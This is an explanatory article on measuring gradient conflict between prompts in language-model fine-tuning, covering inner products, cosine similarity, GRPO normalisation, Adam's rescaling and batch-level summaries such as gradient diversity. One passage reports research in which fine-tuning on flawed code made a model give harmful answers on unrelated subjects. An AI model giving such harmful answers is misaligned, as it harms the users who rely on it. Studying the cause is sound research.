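# Measuring gradient conflict between prompts in language-model fine-tuning

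## What does it mean for training on one prompt to undo progress on another?

Fine-tuning a language model means training an existing model further on a chosen set of prompts. Gradient conflict occurs when the small adjustment that would most quickly improve the model's answers to one prompt would make its answers to another worse. The model uses the same internal numbers for every prompt, so an adjustment made for one can change its answers to all the others.

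Researchers study this largely because fine-tuning sometimes makes a model lose abilities it already had. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that as a model starts to solve some easy problems during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), it gets worse at solving other, hard problems. One way to look for the cause is to compare the adjustments that training on different prompts would make to the model.

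### Parameters, loss and gradient

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and what it has written so far, and draws one. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model's parameters, written together as θ, are the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. A mid-sized model has about seven billion parameters, and training changes them.

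To know which way to change the parameters, a developer needs a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model is doing. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter alone changes slightly. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so an update step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. A small number η, called the step size or learning rate, sets how far they move. When the aim is to increase a quantity, such as the probability of a correct answer, the step goes along the gradient of that quantity.

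A language model uses the same parameters θ for every prompt, whether the prompt asks for algebra, poetry or computer code. Developers share parameters so that what the model learns on one prompt can help with others, including prompts it wasn't trained on. But sharing is also the only way training on one prompt can harm another. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that if each prompt had its own independent policy (in reinforcement learning, the rule that produces responses), following the exact gradient would never lower the success probability on any prompt. When the gradient is estimated from a few sampled responses, that probability can fall temporarily even with independent policies.

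Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the role of sharing directly. They trained a tiny model of about 102,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a faulty automatic checker that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer for each prompt. They varied how many prompts had the same accepted wrong answer. About 2.5% of the probability on accepted answers ended up on wrong ones when every prompt had a different wrong answer, compared with 16%, with a wide spread over ten runs, when all 64 had the same one. When they repeated the training with separate parameters for each prompt, the number of prompts with the same wrong answer made almost no difference.

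### Given responses and sampled responses

In supervised fine-tuning, each prompt comes with a response chosen in advance, and the loss is low when the model gives that response a high probability. Because the prompt and response are both fixed, calculating the gradient for the pair is straightforward and gives a single result.

Reinforcement learning supplies no such response. The model writes its own, and a checker gives each one a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The quantity to raise is the success probability, the chance that one sampled response to prompt x is correct:

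p_θ(x) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y)

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model responds to x with y, and r(x, y) is the reward. The sum runs over every possible response, far too many to list. A standard identity gets round this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and substituting that into the sum turns it into an average over responses drawn from the model itself:

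∇p_θ(x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ], with y sampled from π_θ(· | x)

This is the policy gradient for success probability, which *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses as the per-prompt gradient. It averages the directions that make each correct response more likely, weighting each response by how often it occurs and counting incorrect responses as zero. In practice, a trainer averages over only a few sampled responses, and a new sample gives a somewhat different gradient, which complicates every attempt to measure conflict.

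Trainers usually subtract a baseline from the reward before averaging. As Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain, a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the vectors ∇ log π average to zero over the model's own responses. A good choice of baseline makes the estimate less erratic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, takes its baseline from the samples themselves. It draws a group of G responses to one prompt and gives response i the advantage

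A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two responses out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. The update makes the two correct responses more likely and the six incorrect ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are incorrect, every advantage is zero, so the prompt contributes no reward-driven update on that step.

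Researchers dispute the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it gives questions of different difficulty unequal weight, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when rewards are 0 or 1, a prompt's update points from the average direction of its incorrect responses towards that of its correct ones, with or without the division. Only the update's length differs. The division therefore cannot create or remove a conflict between two prompts' updates computed from the same samples, but it can change which prompt dominates when the trainer adds the updates together.

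### From one prompt's step to another prompt's success

Take two prompts, A and B, and one step of size η along A's gradient. Parameter i moves by η times its entry in A's gradient. B's success probability responds to that movement at a rate given by the matching entry in B's own gradient, so this parameter contributes roughly η times the product of the two entries. Adding up over all parameters gives

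p_B(θ + η∇p_A) ≈ p_B(θ) + η ⟨∇p_A, ∇p_B⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The step for A also helps B if the inner product is positive, but makes B worse if it is negative, which is called gradient conflict. The rule is first-order. It treats each prompt's success probability as linear near the current parameters, so it becomes unreliable when the step is long enough for curvature to matter. The rule is also symmetric. To this approximation, with the same step size η, a step along B's gradient changes A by as much as a step along A's gradient changes B.

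The same reasoning applies to single responses. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) derives that an update on response y to prompt x changes the log-probability of response y′ to prompt x′ by about η times the advantage of y times the inner product of the two responses' gradients. A negative advantage reverses the sign of this change, so lowering the probability of a wrong answer to prompt A also lowers the probability of any response to prompt B with a similar gradient, including a correct one.

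Ren and Sutherland derived a form of the rule for supervised fine-tuning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes it as the product of the similarity between two examples' gradients, a term for the error on the training example, and a factor that converts the model's raw scores into log-probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that on images of handwritten digits, the similarity term stayed fairly stable through training while the error term gradually changed, but it warns that applying the framework to language models is not straightforward.

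### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters, θ, which start at (0, 0), and each prompt is described by a pair of numbers, φ. The model's probability of success on a prompt is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−θ·φ)), which is 0.5 when θ·φ is zero and rises towards 1 as θ·φ grows. Prompt A has φ_A = (1, 0) and prompt B has φ_B = (−0.6, 0.8).

The gradient of a logistic probability p is p(1 − p)φ. Both prompts start at p = 0.5, so their gradients are 0.25φ, which is (0.25, 0) for A and (−0.15, 0.2) for B. The inner product of these gradients is 0.25 × (−0.15) + 0 × 0.2 = −0.0375. Dividing by the product of their lengths, 0.25 × 0.25, gives a cosine similarity of −0.6, a measure of conflict that ignores the gradients' lengths. For a step of size 1 on A, the first-order rule predicts that B's probability will fall from 0.5 to 0.4625. It actually falls to 0.4626.

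| Step of size 1 along | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| no step | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A's gradient | 0.562 | 0.463 |
| B's gradient | 0.463 | 0.562 |
| the sum of both gradients | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The approximation is inaccurate for a step ten times as long. The rule then predicts 0.125 for B, while the true value is 0.182. For A it predicts 1.125, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

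In the last row of the table, a step that serves both prompts raises both success probabilities even though the gradients conflict, but each rises more slowly than it would with a step for that prompt alone. Each gradient in this example is always a positive multiple of its φ, so the cosine stays at −0.6 wherever the parameters are, and the conflict never goes away. Even so, repeated joint steps move θ in the direction (1, 2), and by (10, 20) both success probabilities exceed 0.9999.

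Conflict can be much stronger than this. Barakat and colleagues construct two prompts that have almost identical descriptions, (1, −0.1) and (1, 0.1), but call for opposite answers. The cosine between their gradients is about −0.98, so a training step on one prompt almost completely undoes an equally large step on the other.

### Ray interference

The idea appeared earlier in reinforcement learning. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that has to pick the right action in each of several situations, sharing some parameters across them. In their smallest case, with two situations and two actions, the cosine between the two gradients is −0.5 everywhere. In what they called winner-take-all regions, following the combined gradient improves performance in one situation while performance in the others stalls or gets worse.

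The two-prompt example has such regions too. If A still starts at 0.5 but B starts at 0.1, B's gradient is much shorter, because p(1 − p) is 0.09 instead of 0.25. A's gradient then outweighs B's in the sum, so one joint step of size 1 raises A to 0.549 but lowers B to 0.095, even though the step trains on both prompts.

A long plateau can follow. Once the learner has mastered A, A's gradient shrinks to almost nothing and B can begin to improve. But B starts from a low success probability, so the learner generates few successes to learn from and B's gradient is tiny too. Schaul and colleagues removed the plateaus in their two-situation case by training directly on the correct actions, as supervised learning does, although the cosine was still −0.5. The same measured conflict therefore came with a serious slowdown under one training method but not the other.

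### Conflict, interference and transfer

Papers often use the same term for claims that need different evidence. The gradients from two prompts conflict at a particular setting of the model's parameters if their inner product is negative. Barakat and colleagues note that their analysis of conflict is local in this sense and does not imply a steady decline over many training steps, because the gradients change as the model does.

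Negative interference occurs when an actual update on some prompts lowers performance on another prompt. Conflict makes this likely if the update is a small step on A alone, but a real update usually combines many prompts, and the others in the batch may offset the damage or add to it.

Measuring negative transfer requires comparing two whole training runs, one with the other prompts and one without them. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it for tasks as a shortfall in the performance of a jointly trained model relative to one trained on the target task alone. It can occur even if performance never drops. If training in the example stopped after a single joint step, B would be at 0.525, above its starting point but below the 0.562 it would have reached alone. If training continued, the shortfall would almost disappear.

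The literature uses "interference" and "negative transfer" inconsistently, so the terms alone don't show which claim an author is making. Schaul and colleagues call a negative cosine "negative transfer (interference)". *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) says that conflicting gradients may cause negative transfer, and gives "negative interference" as another name for negative transfer. Barakat and colleagues define negative interference between prompts by the sign of the inner product, whereas Nguyen and colleagues use the term for a measured fall in the likelihood of correct solutions to other problems. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) treats conflict and negative transfer as separate and describes their relationship as poorly understood.

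The claims also take different amounts of work to check. Checking for interference requires testing the model before and after an update, and checking for transfer requires a second training run without the other prompts. Measuring conflict requires only two gradients from the current model, so researchers would like to use it as a proxy for the other two.

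## How is the conflict between two prompts' gradients calculated?

Researchers calculate conflict from the two prompts' gradients, g_A and g_B, with one line of arithmetic. They use several formulas, which can give different answers about whether training will harm a prompt. The result also depends on how the researcher or the training method changed the gradients beforehand.

### Inner product, cosine similarity and agreement score

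The inner product of two gradients equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

⟨g_A, g_B⟩ = |g_A| |g_B| cos(g_A, g_B)

The sign of the inner product comes entirely from the cosine, because lengths are never negative, but its size also depends on the lengths of the two gradients. By the first-order rule, the inner product therefore predicts whether B will lose from a step on A and how much. The cosine similarity alone predicts only the sign of the change in B. Even if the trainer moves the parameters a fixed distance s, regardless of the length of A's gradient, B changes by about s|g_B| times the cosine, so the size of the change still depends on the length of B's gradient.

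The two measures can rank pairs of prompts in opposite orders. For the two near-identical prompts that Barakat and colleagues constructed, the cosine is about −0.98 but the inner product is only about −0.01. Both gradients are short because the model solves one prompt about 86% of the time and the other about 10%. Prompts A and B in the earlier example have a less negative cosine, −0.6, but an inner product of −0.0375, so a step with the same η does nearly four times as much damage.

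The choice matters more when gradient lengths vary more. In the experiments in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), gradients from different examples had fairly similar lengths, and conflicts in direction could be stronger between examples than between tasks. In reinforcement learning, gradient length also depends on how often the model solves the prompt, so an easy prompt and a hard one can have gradients of very different lengths.

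A gradient's length can also be mostly noise, which is a reason to prefer the cosine to the inner product. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, tested both measures as ways of choosing training problems, after replacing the rewards on half of the problems with coin flips. The cosine separated the corrupted problems from the clean ones better, and training on the problems it selected produced a better model. A coin-flip reward has an expected gradient of zero, but a finite sample of responses still produces a gradient of some length, and that length affects the inner product.

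The agreement score compares a prompt with the whole training set instead of with one other prompt. Barakat and colleagues, who use it to explain why training for pass@k can lower pass@1, define it as

a(x) = ⟨∇p(x), average of ∇p over all prompts⟩

If the score is negative, a small gradient step on x alone would lower the average success probability. Because the inner product is symmetric, a small step along the average gradient would also lower the success probability on x. The average of the scores is the squared length of the average gradient, which can't be negative, so at least one prompt has a score of zero or more.

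The table gives all three measures for the two-prompt example, first with both success probabilities at 0.5 and then with B's at 0.1.

| Measure | A at 0.5, B at 0.5 | A at 0.5, B at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | −0.0375 | −0.0135 |
| Cosine similarity | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Agreement score of A | 0.0125 | 0.0245 |
| Agreement score of B | 0.0125 | −0.0027 |

When both prompts start at 0.5, each prompt's gradient agrees with the average gradient, even though the two conflict with each other. When B starts at 0.1, a joint step lowers B to 0.095. The inner product is closer to zero in this second case and the cosine is the same, so B's agreement score is the only measure that changes sign.

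### An average over pairs of correct responses

For policy gradients, Barakat and colleagues rewrite the inner product in terms of individual responses, with y sampled for prompt x and y′ sampled independently for prompt x′:

⟨∇p(x), ∇p(x′)⟩ = E[ r(x, y) r(x′, y′) ⟨∇ log π(y | x), ∇ log π(y′ | x′)⟩ ]

The product of the two rewards is 1 if both responses are correct and 0 otherwise, so only pairs of correct responses contribute. The inner product of the two prompts' gradients is therefore the probability that both responses are correct, p(x)p(x′), times the average inner product of the log-probability gradients over correct pairs. In the two-prompt example, the log-probability of a correct response has gradient (1 − p)φ, which is 0.5φ for each prompt. The inner product for a correct pair is 0.25 × (−0.6) = −0.15. Both responses are correct a quarter of the time, which gives −0.0375 again.

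Two prompts conflict if making correct responses to one more likely makes correct responses to the other less likely, on average. Individual pairs of correct responses, one to each prompt, can either conflict or support each other. For example, if the model solves an algebra problem sometimes by factoring and sometimes by trial and error, one method may conflict with its solutions to another problem while the other method supports them. The measured conflict can therefore change as the model comes to prefer one method, even if its success probability stays the same.

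On average, incorrect responses give the same information as correct ones. Yang and colleagues show that the log-probability gradient averages ∇p/p over correct responses and −∇p/(1 − p) over incorrect ones. The inner product of the two prompts' gradients therefore also equals (1 − p(x))(1 − p(x′)) times the average inner product between the log-probability gradients of incorrect responses, one from each prompt.

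### When a joint step harms one of the prompts

Suppose the trainer gives A weight w and B weight 1, and takes a step of size η along w·g_A + g_B. To first order, B's success probability changes by

η( w⟨g_A, g_B⟩ + |g_B|² ) = η|g_B| ( |g_B| − w|g_A|c )

where c is the size of the negative cosine, 0.6 in the example. B's own gradient always pushes B's success probability up, while A's gradient pushes it down. B loses if

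w|g_A|c > |g_B|

When both prompts start at 0.5, both gradients have length 0.25, so the joint step lowers B only if w is greater than 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Equal weights are below that threshold, which is why the joint step raised both prompts to 0.525. If A has three times the weight of B, a step of size 1 moves θ to (0.6, 0.2), which raises A to 0.646 but lowers B to about 0.450. The cosine is −0.6 with either weighting. When B starts at 0.1, its gradient has a length of only 0.09 and the threshold falls to 0.6, so equal weights lowered B in that case.

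A small enough joint step with positive weights can't harm both prompts. That would require both w|g_A|c > |g_B| and |g_B|c > w|g_A|. Multiplying the two inequalities gives c² > 1, which is impossible for a cosine.

In a larger batch, each prompt's own gradient does less to offset conflict with the others. With n equally weighted prompts, the improvement in B is proportional to |g_B|² plus the sum of B's inner products with the other n − 1 gradients. Suppose 100 gradients all have the same length and each of the other 99 has a cosine of −0.02 with B's. In units of |g_B|², B's own gradient contributes 1 and the others contribute −1.98, so B gets worse even though each pairwise conflict is small. If instead one gradient has a cosine of −0.9 with B's and the other 98 are orthogonal to it, the total is 0.1 and B improves. The agreement score accounts for all of this when the batch is the whole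 training set. If a prompt is outside the current batch, its own gradient isn't in the sum, so it gets worse whenever its inner products with the gradients in the batch sum to less than zero.

### What GRPO's normalisation changes

For one group of sampled responses, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes only the length of a prompt's update. But the divisor varies between groups, so the average update over many groups could conceivably point in a different direction than it would without the division.

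Yang and colleagues prove that it does not when rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose n of the k responses in a group are correct. Multiply each response's gradient of the log-probability by its reward minus the group mean, and add up the results. Using the averages for correct and incorrect responses given above, the expected sum is

n(k − n) / (k p(1 − p)) × ∇p

This is a positive multiple of ∇p for every mixed group. The standard deviation depends only on n, so dividing by it and averaging over n still gives a positive multiple of ∇p. Groups that are all correct or all incorrect contribute nothing. A prompt's expected GRPO gradient is therefore a positive multiple of ∇p if its success probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Because the group mean includes the response's own reward, subtracting it also multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/k, or 7/8 for a group of eight, without changing its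 direction.

The proof assumes that the responses come from the current model and that the rewards are binary. It leaves out clipping, which limits how far an update can change a response's probability, and the penalty that some trainers add for moving away from a reference model. Yang and colleagues give a counterexample for non-binary rewards, in which three equally likely responses have rewards 0, 1 and 3 and are sampled in groups of two. Dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which reward is higher, so 3 against 0 counts the same as 1 against 0. The true gradient is proportional to (−4, −1, 5) and the expected normalised gradient to (−2, 0, 2), so their directions differ by about 11 degrees.

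Even with binary rewards, GRPO can change the direction of the gradient summed over prompts, because it scales each prompt's gradient by a different factor. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that with groups of 16 responses this factor is about 3.16 at a success probability of 0.05 and about 1.87 at 0.5. GRPO therefore gives harder prompts more relative weight than the plain gradient does. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the pattern for the case where the true success probability p replaces the group's statistics. The length of GRPO's gradient then contains the factor √(p(1 − p)) instead of the plain gradient's p(1 − p). When p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the plain factor shrinks more than fivefold, but its square root shrinks only a little more than twofold. With real groups, harder prompts gain less weight, because at p = 0.05 about 44%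 of groups of 16 contain no correct response and contribute nothing.

GRPO's normalisation can change whether a prompt gains or loses from a step. Suppose prompt A has a success rate of 0.5, prompt B has a success rate of 0.15, and the cosine between their expected gradients is −0.6. B's plain gradient has length 0.1275, and the component of A's gradient opposing it is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so B loses from an equally weighted step. For groups of 16, Kim and Barke's formula multiplies B's gradient by about 2.47. B's length becomes 0.315 and A's opposing component becomes 0.281, so B gains. The normalisation turns the summed gradient by about 12 degrees but leaves the cosine at −0.6. A researcher who wants to know whether GRPO will harm a prompt therefore needs to compare that prompt's gradient with the GRPO-weighted sum.

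### Dividing by response length

The version of the GRPO objective in *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. In supervised fine-tuning with one fixed response per prompt, this division only shortens the gradients of prompts with long responses, which changes how much each prompt counts in the sum but not the cosine between any two prompts' gradients.

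In reinforcement learning, dividing by response length can also change the cosine. Each prompt has many possible responses, and the division is equivalent to dividing each response's advantage by its length. If two correct responses have equal advantages, each token in a 100-token response gets ten times the weight of each token in a 1,000-token response. Long incorrect responses likewise count less than short ones. The expected gradient then points towards a mixture of being correct and having a particular length, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a multiple of ∇p. Yang and colleagues' result doesn't cover this variant because their gradient uses the log-probability of the whole response. Kim and Barke don't divide by length either.

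### Subtracting the mean gradient

Some researchers subtract the average gradient from every gradient before taking cosines, a step called mean-centring. This removes what the gradients have in common, which makes their differences easier to see. It also makes some cosines negative, even if none were before.

After centring, the n gradients add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length equals the sum of the individual squared lengths, which are positive, plus twice the inner product of each pair, so the inner products must add up to a negative number. If the centred gradients all have the same length, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(n − 1). With two prompts, the cosine is always −1. For example, the gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, so training on either prompt would help the other almost as much as itself. Centring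 turns them into (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), which point in opposite directions.

With hundreds of gradients, the average inner product over all pairs is close to zero after centring, but centring still affects comparisons between two groups. If the gradients are split into two equal groups, the groups' average centred gradients are exact opposites. The average inner product across the groups is then minus a quarter of the squared distance between their average gradients before centring, which is negative whenever those averages differ.

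Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model to write code with security flaws can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. To investigate why, Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared gradients from 400 such examples with gradients from 400 that had the same responses but in which the user asks for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Giordani used a 32-billion-parameter model but took gradients for only one layer's weights, about 26 million numbers per example. Cosines between gradients from the same set were often positive, while cosines between gradients from different sets were often near zero or negative. Giordani interprets this as "distinct and opposing learning signals".

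It is unclear whether Giordani centred the gradients or the cosines between them. In the main text, Giordani refers to mean-centred gradients, which suggests subtracting the average gradient from each one. In that case, the average inner product between the sets could not have been positive, whatever the original gradients were. In the appendix, however, Giordani defines the 800-by-800 matrix of cosines and then writes "we mean center the matrix, column wise". If this means the cosines were centred, an original cosine of 0.90 in a column that averages 0.93 would become −0.03. On either reading, a negative value means that two examples' gradients are less alike than average, not that training on one example would make the model worse at the other.

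The pattern is still evidence that the user's stated purpose changes the gradient systematically, at least in that layer. But showing that the two sets oppose each other would require negative cosines between the uncentred gradients. Giordani calls the evidence circumstantial and notes that structural differences between the datasets could have caused the effect.

### The raw gradient and the optimiser's update

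All the calculations so far assume that the trainer moves the parameters along the gradient. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW instead. These are adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step for each parameter separately. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, write Adam's update for a loss with gradient g as

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

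θ ← θ − η m / (√v + ε)

m is a running average of past gradients and v is a running average of their squares, both computed entry by entry. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The update scales down the step for parameters whose gradient entries have been large and scales it up for those whose entries have been small. The last line has a plus sign when the aim is to increase success.

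The rescaling can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose A's gradient is (0.2, 0.1) and B's is (−0.1, 0.15). Their inner product is −0.005, so they conflict, and a small step along either raw gradient would make the other prompt slightly worse. On Adam's first step, after the usual correction for the averages starting at zero, m equals the gradient and √v its absolute value, so every entry of the update is η or −η. A first step on A moves the parameters in the direction (1, 1), whose inner product with B's gradient is +0.05, so B improves. A first step on B moves them in the direction (−1, 1), whose inner product with A's gradient is −0.1, so A gets worse.

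*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies two ways AdamW differs from plain gradient descent. Its running averages carry the effects of earlier batches into later steps, and its rescaling makes the update a nonlinear function of the gradient. Because of this nonlinearity, the update for a batch is not the sum of the updates its prompts would have produced separately. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that Adam is also insensitive to the overall scale of the gradients. Multiplying every gradient by 7/8 therefore makes almost no difference to the update, but giving one prompt more weight than another within the same sum still changes it.

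The alternative is to compare a prompt's gradient with the update that the optimiser actually applied. If a step changes the parameters by Δθ, the first-order prediction for B is

change in p_B ≈ ⟨∇p_B, Δθ⟩

This includes the effects of momentum, rescaling and every other prompt in the batch. Dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) defines this cosine for both Adam's update and the raw gradient, so the difference between them shows what the optimiser contributed. It also defines the fraction of the update that is orthogonal to the raw gradient. Its update excludes weight decay, which separately pulls the parameters towards zero.

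The comparison shows what a whole step did to B, but not how much of that was due to A. To estimate one example's share, researchers hold the optimiser's running averages fixed and apply only its rescaling to that example's gradient. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) do this for several optimisers in *OptiSelect*. For AdamW, they divide each entry of the example's gradient by √v + ε, then take the inner product with a target gradient. With v fixed, the measure is symmetric between two prompts again. They note that the result need not match the real update. The method also works poorly for some optimisers, such as Lion, which uses only the signs of a mixture of the running average and the current gradient. The running average usually determines those signs, so almost every example gets the same direction and nearly the same score.

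Raw gradients can mislead when a model is trained with Adam, but it is uncertain by how much. Ding and colleagues compared scores based on raw gradients with examples' true contributions to an Adam-trained model, and reported a correlation of about 0.11 in one place and about 0.74 in another. Their own scores, which use Adam's update, had a correlation above 0.99. Raw gradients can still be useful. Yang and colleagues trained with AdamW and got better results by choosing problems using the cosine between raw gradients than by choosing at random. In Fan and colleagues' pretraining experiments, scores that used AdamW's rescaling were the best for choosing data, even when the model was trained with a different optimiser, Muon. But predicting whether performance on a particular prompt will get worse requires the correct sign for that prompt, while choosing useful data requires only a rough ranking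 of examples.

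## How is conflict summarised across a whole batch of prompts?

A batch of 100 prompts has 4,950 pairs of gradients, so researchers usually summarise them with a single number. Several such numbers are in use, and most measure how much the gradients differ but not whether a joint step will worsen performance on any prompt.

### Gradient diversity

Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Diversity*, define the diversity of n gradients g₁, …, gₙ as

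Δ = Σ |g_i|² / |Σ g_i|²

The numerator ignores the gradients' directions. The denominator depends on them, because expanding it gives

|Σ g_i|² = Σ |g_i|² + Σ_{i≠j} ⟨g_i, g_j⟩

where the last sum counts every pair of different prompts twice. If all n gradients are identical and have length L, the numerator is nL² and the denominator is (nL)², so Δ = 1/n, the lowest value possible. If the gradients are orthogonal, the last sum is zero and Δ = 1. Diversity exceeds 1 only when the inner products between different prompts sum to a negative number, and it has no upper limit, because the denominator goes to zero as the gradients cancel.

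When all the gradients have length L and their mean pairwise cosine is c, the last sum is n(n − 1)L²c. Dividing through by nL² gives

Δ = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)c)

In a large batch, even a very small mean cosine can halve the diversity. For 100 gradients with a mean cosine of 0.01, Δ = 1/1.99, or about 0.50. With a mean cosine of −0.005, Δ is about 1.98.

A diversity above 1 means that, in total across the batch, the prompts' gradients reduce each other's progress more than they add to it. It doesn't show whether any prompt ends up worse off. In the earlier two-prompt example, diversity is 2.5 when both success probabilities start at 0.5, and a joint step raises both. When B starts at 0.1 instead, diversity is about 1.62, but the joint step lowers B's success probability.

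### How large a batch can usefully be

Yin and colleagues developed the measure to answer a question about computing speed. Many processors can calculate the gradients of a large batch in parallel, but beyond some batch size the extra examples stop helping. In their analysis, each step adds up the gradients of B randomly chosen examples without dividing by B. The progress from such a step has a part that grows in proportion to B, minus a penalty for overshooting that grows with the squared length of the step. That squared length is, on average,

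B M² (1 + (B − 1)/(nΔ))

where M² is the mean squared length of a single gradient. As long as B is well below nΔ, the bracket is close to 1, and one step on B examples achieves about as much as B separate steps. Yin and colleagues call nΔ the batch-size bound. They prove that if B − 1 never exceeds δ times the bound, large batches reach an error of at most (1 + δ/2)ε with the same number of gradient calculations that single examples need to reach ε. They also show that on some problems, larger batches do slow training down.

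The bound on useful batch size is 1 when all the gradients are identical, since adding a second example then does no more than taking a longer step, and n, the number of examples, when they are orthogonal. For gradients of equal length with a mean pairwise cosine of c, the bound approaches 1/c as the dataset grows. A mean cosine of 0.01 therefore limits the useful batch size to about 100, however many prompts there are.

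For this purpose, it doesn't matter why diversity is high. Yin and colleagues point out that it is high both when gradients are almost orthogonal and when they point in opposite directions. Orthogonal gradients each improve their own prompt without harming the others, while opposite gradients counteract each other. If the gradients cancel completely, the bound is infinite, but only because the average gradient is zero and there is no progress for a large batch to lose. Noise also raises diversity, which is part of the reason Yin and colleagues recommend dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

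Their use of "conflict" can also mislead. In a section on "sparse conflicts", two gradients conflict if they change any of the same parameters, even in the same direction.

In *DIVEBATCH*, Chen, Wang and Sundaram (2025) turned the bound into a training method. They estimate diversity from the gradients collected during one pass through the data, although the parameters change along the way, because calculating it exactly would require every example's gradient at the current parameters before choosing the batch. The next pass uses a batch size of δnΔ, up to a fixed maximum. On three image-recognition datasets, the method came within 1% of the final performance 1.06 to 5 times faster than its competitors. It is less clear how much of this speedup came from tracking diversity. In a test with logistic regression, large values of δ worked best, which meant starting with small batches and switching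 to the maximum size after a few passes, and a fixed schedule could do the same.

DiveBatch treats all diversity alike, so it responds to conflict by enlarging the batch. *GIFT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had to separate the two kinds of diversity. Its method trains a model with both reinforcement learning and distillation, in which the model imitates a teacher. Here the teacher is a copy of the model that has seen extra information, such as a reference solution. For each token of a response, the method compares the two training signals' gradients with respect to the model's raw scores for the next token. If the two gradients have equal length and cosine a, their diversity is 1/(1 + a). This is 1/2 when they are identical, 1 when they are orthogonal and 2 at a cosine of −0.5, and it goes to infinity as they cancel.

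Li and colleagues cite high diversity as a reason to value orthogonal guidance from the teacher, but note that the most diverse guidance directly opposes the reinforcement-learning gradient. They therefore rank tokens first by the sign of the inner product. As training proceeds, fewer tokens receive distillation, and the conflicting ones lose it first. The method achieved relative improvements of up to 9.5% on hard mathematics benchmarks. This result supports filtering by the sign of the inner product, at least between two signals on one token, more than it supports using diversity to measure conflict.

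### Other summaries

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on why rewording a question changes a model's answer, uses four other summaries:

- The mean pairwise cosine.
- Sign disagreement, the share of parameters for which at least two gradients have opposite signs.
- Cancellation, 1 − |average gradient| / (average gradient length), which is the share of magnitude that averaging removes.
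- The effective number of directions. The eigenvalues of the table of pairwise cosines show how the gradients are spread over perpendicular directions. Dividing the eigenvalues by their total gives shares p_r, and the measure is exp(−Σ p_r ln p_r). Gradients spread evenly over k directions score k.

Another option is to count the share of pairs with a negative cosine.

These numbers can lead to very different conclusions. For example, two batches might each contain 100 prompts whose gradients all have the same length. In the first, 60 gradients point one way and 40 point exactly the other way. In the second, every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.03.

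| Summary | 60 against 40 | Every cosine 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient diversity | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cancellation | 80% | 80% |
| Share of negative pairs | 48% | 0% |
| Effective number of directions | 1 | 97 |
| Prompts that a small joint step harms | 40 | 0 |

The first three rows match because, for gradients of equal length, they express the same quantity on different scales. In that case, cancellation is 1 − 1/√(nΔ). Cancellation alone isn't evidence of conflict, since it is 90% for 100 orthogonal gradients of equal length, even though a small step along their average improves every prompt.

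The effective number of directions is lower in the batch with the conflict. Sadrieh says a value of 1 means that all the gradients share an update direction, but exactly opposite gradients also score 1 because they lie on the same line.

The share of negative pairs does separate these two batches, but it counts a pair with a cosine of −0.001 the same as one with a cosine of −0.9. To find out which prompts a joint step will harm, a researcher needs the inner product of each prompt's gradient with the whole update, which none of the summaries includes.

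### Differently worded versions of the same question

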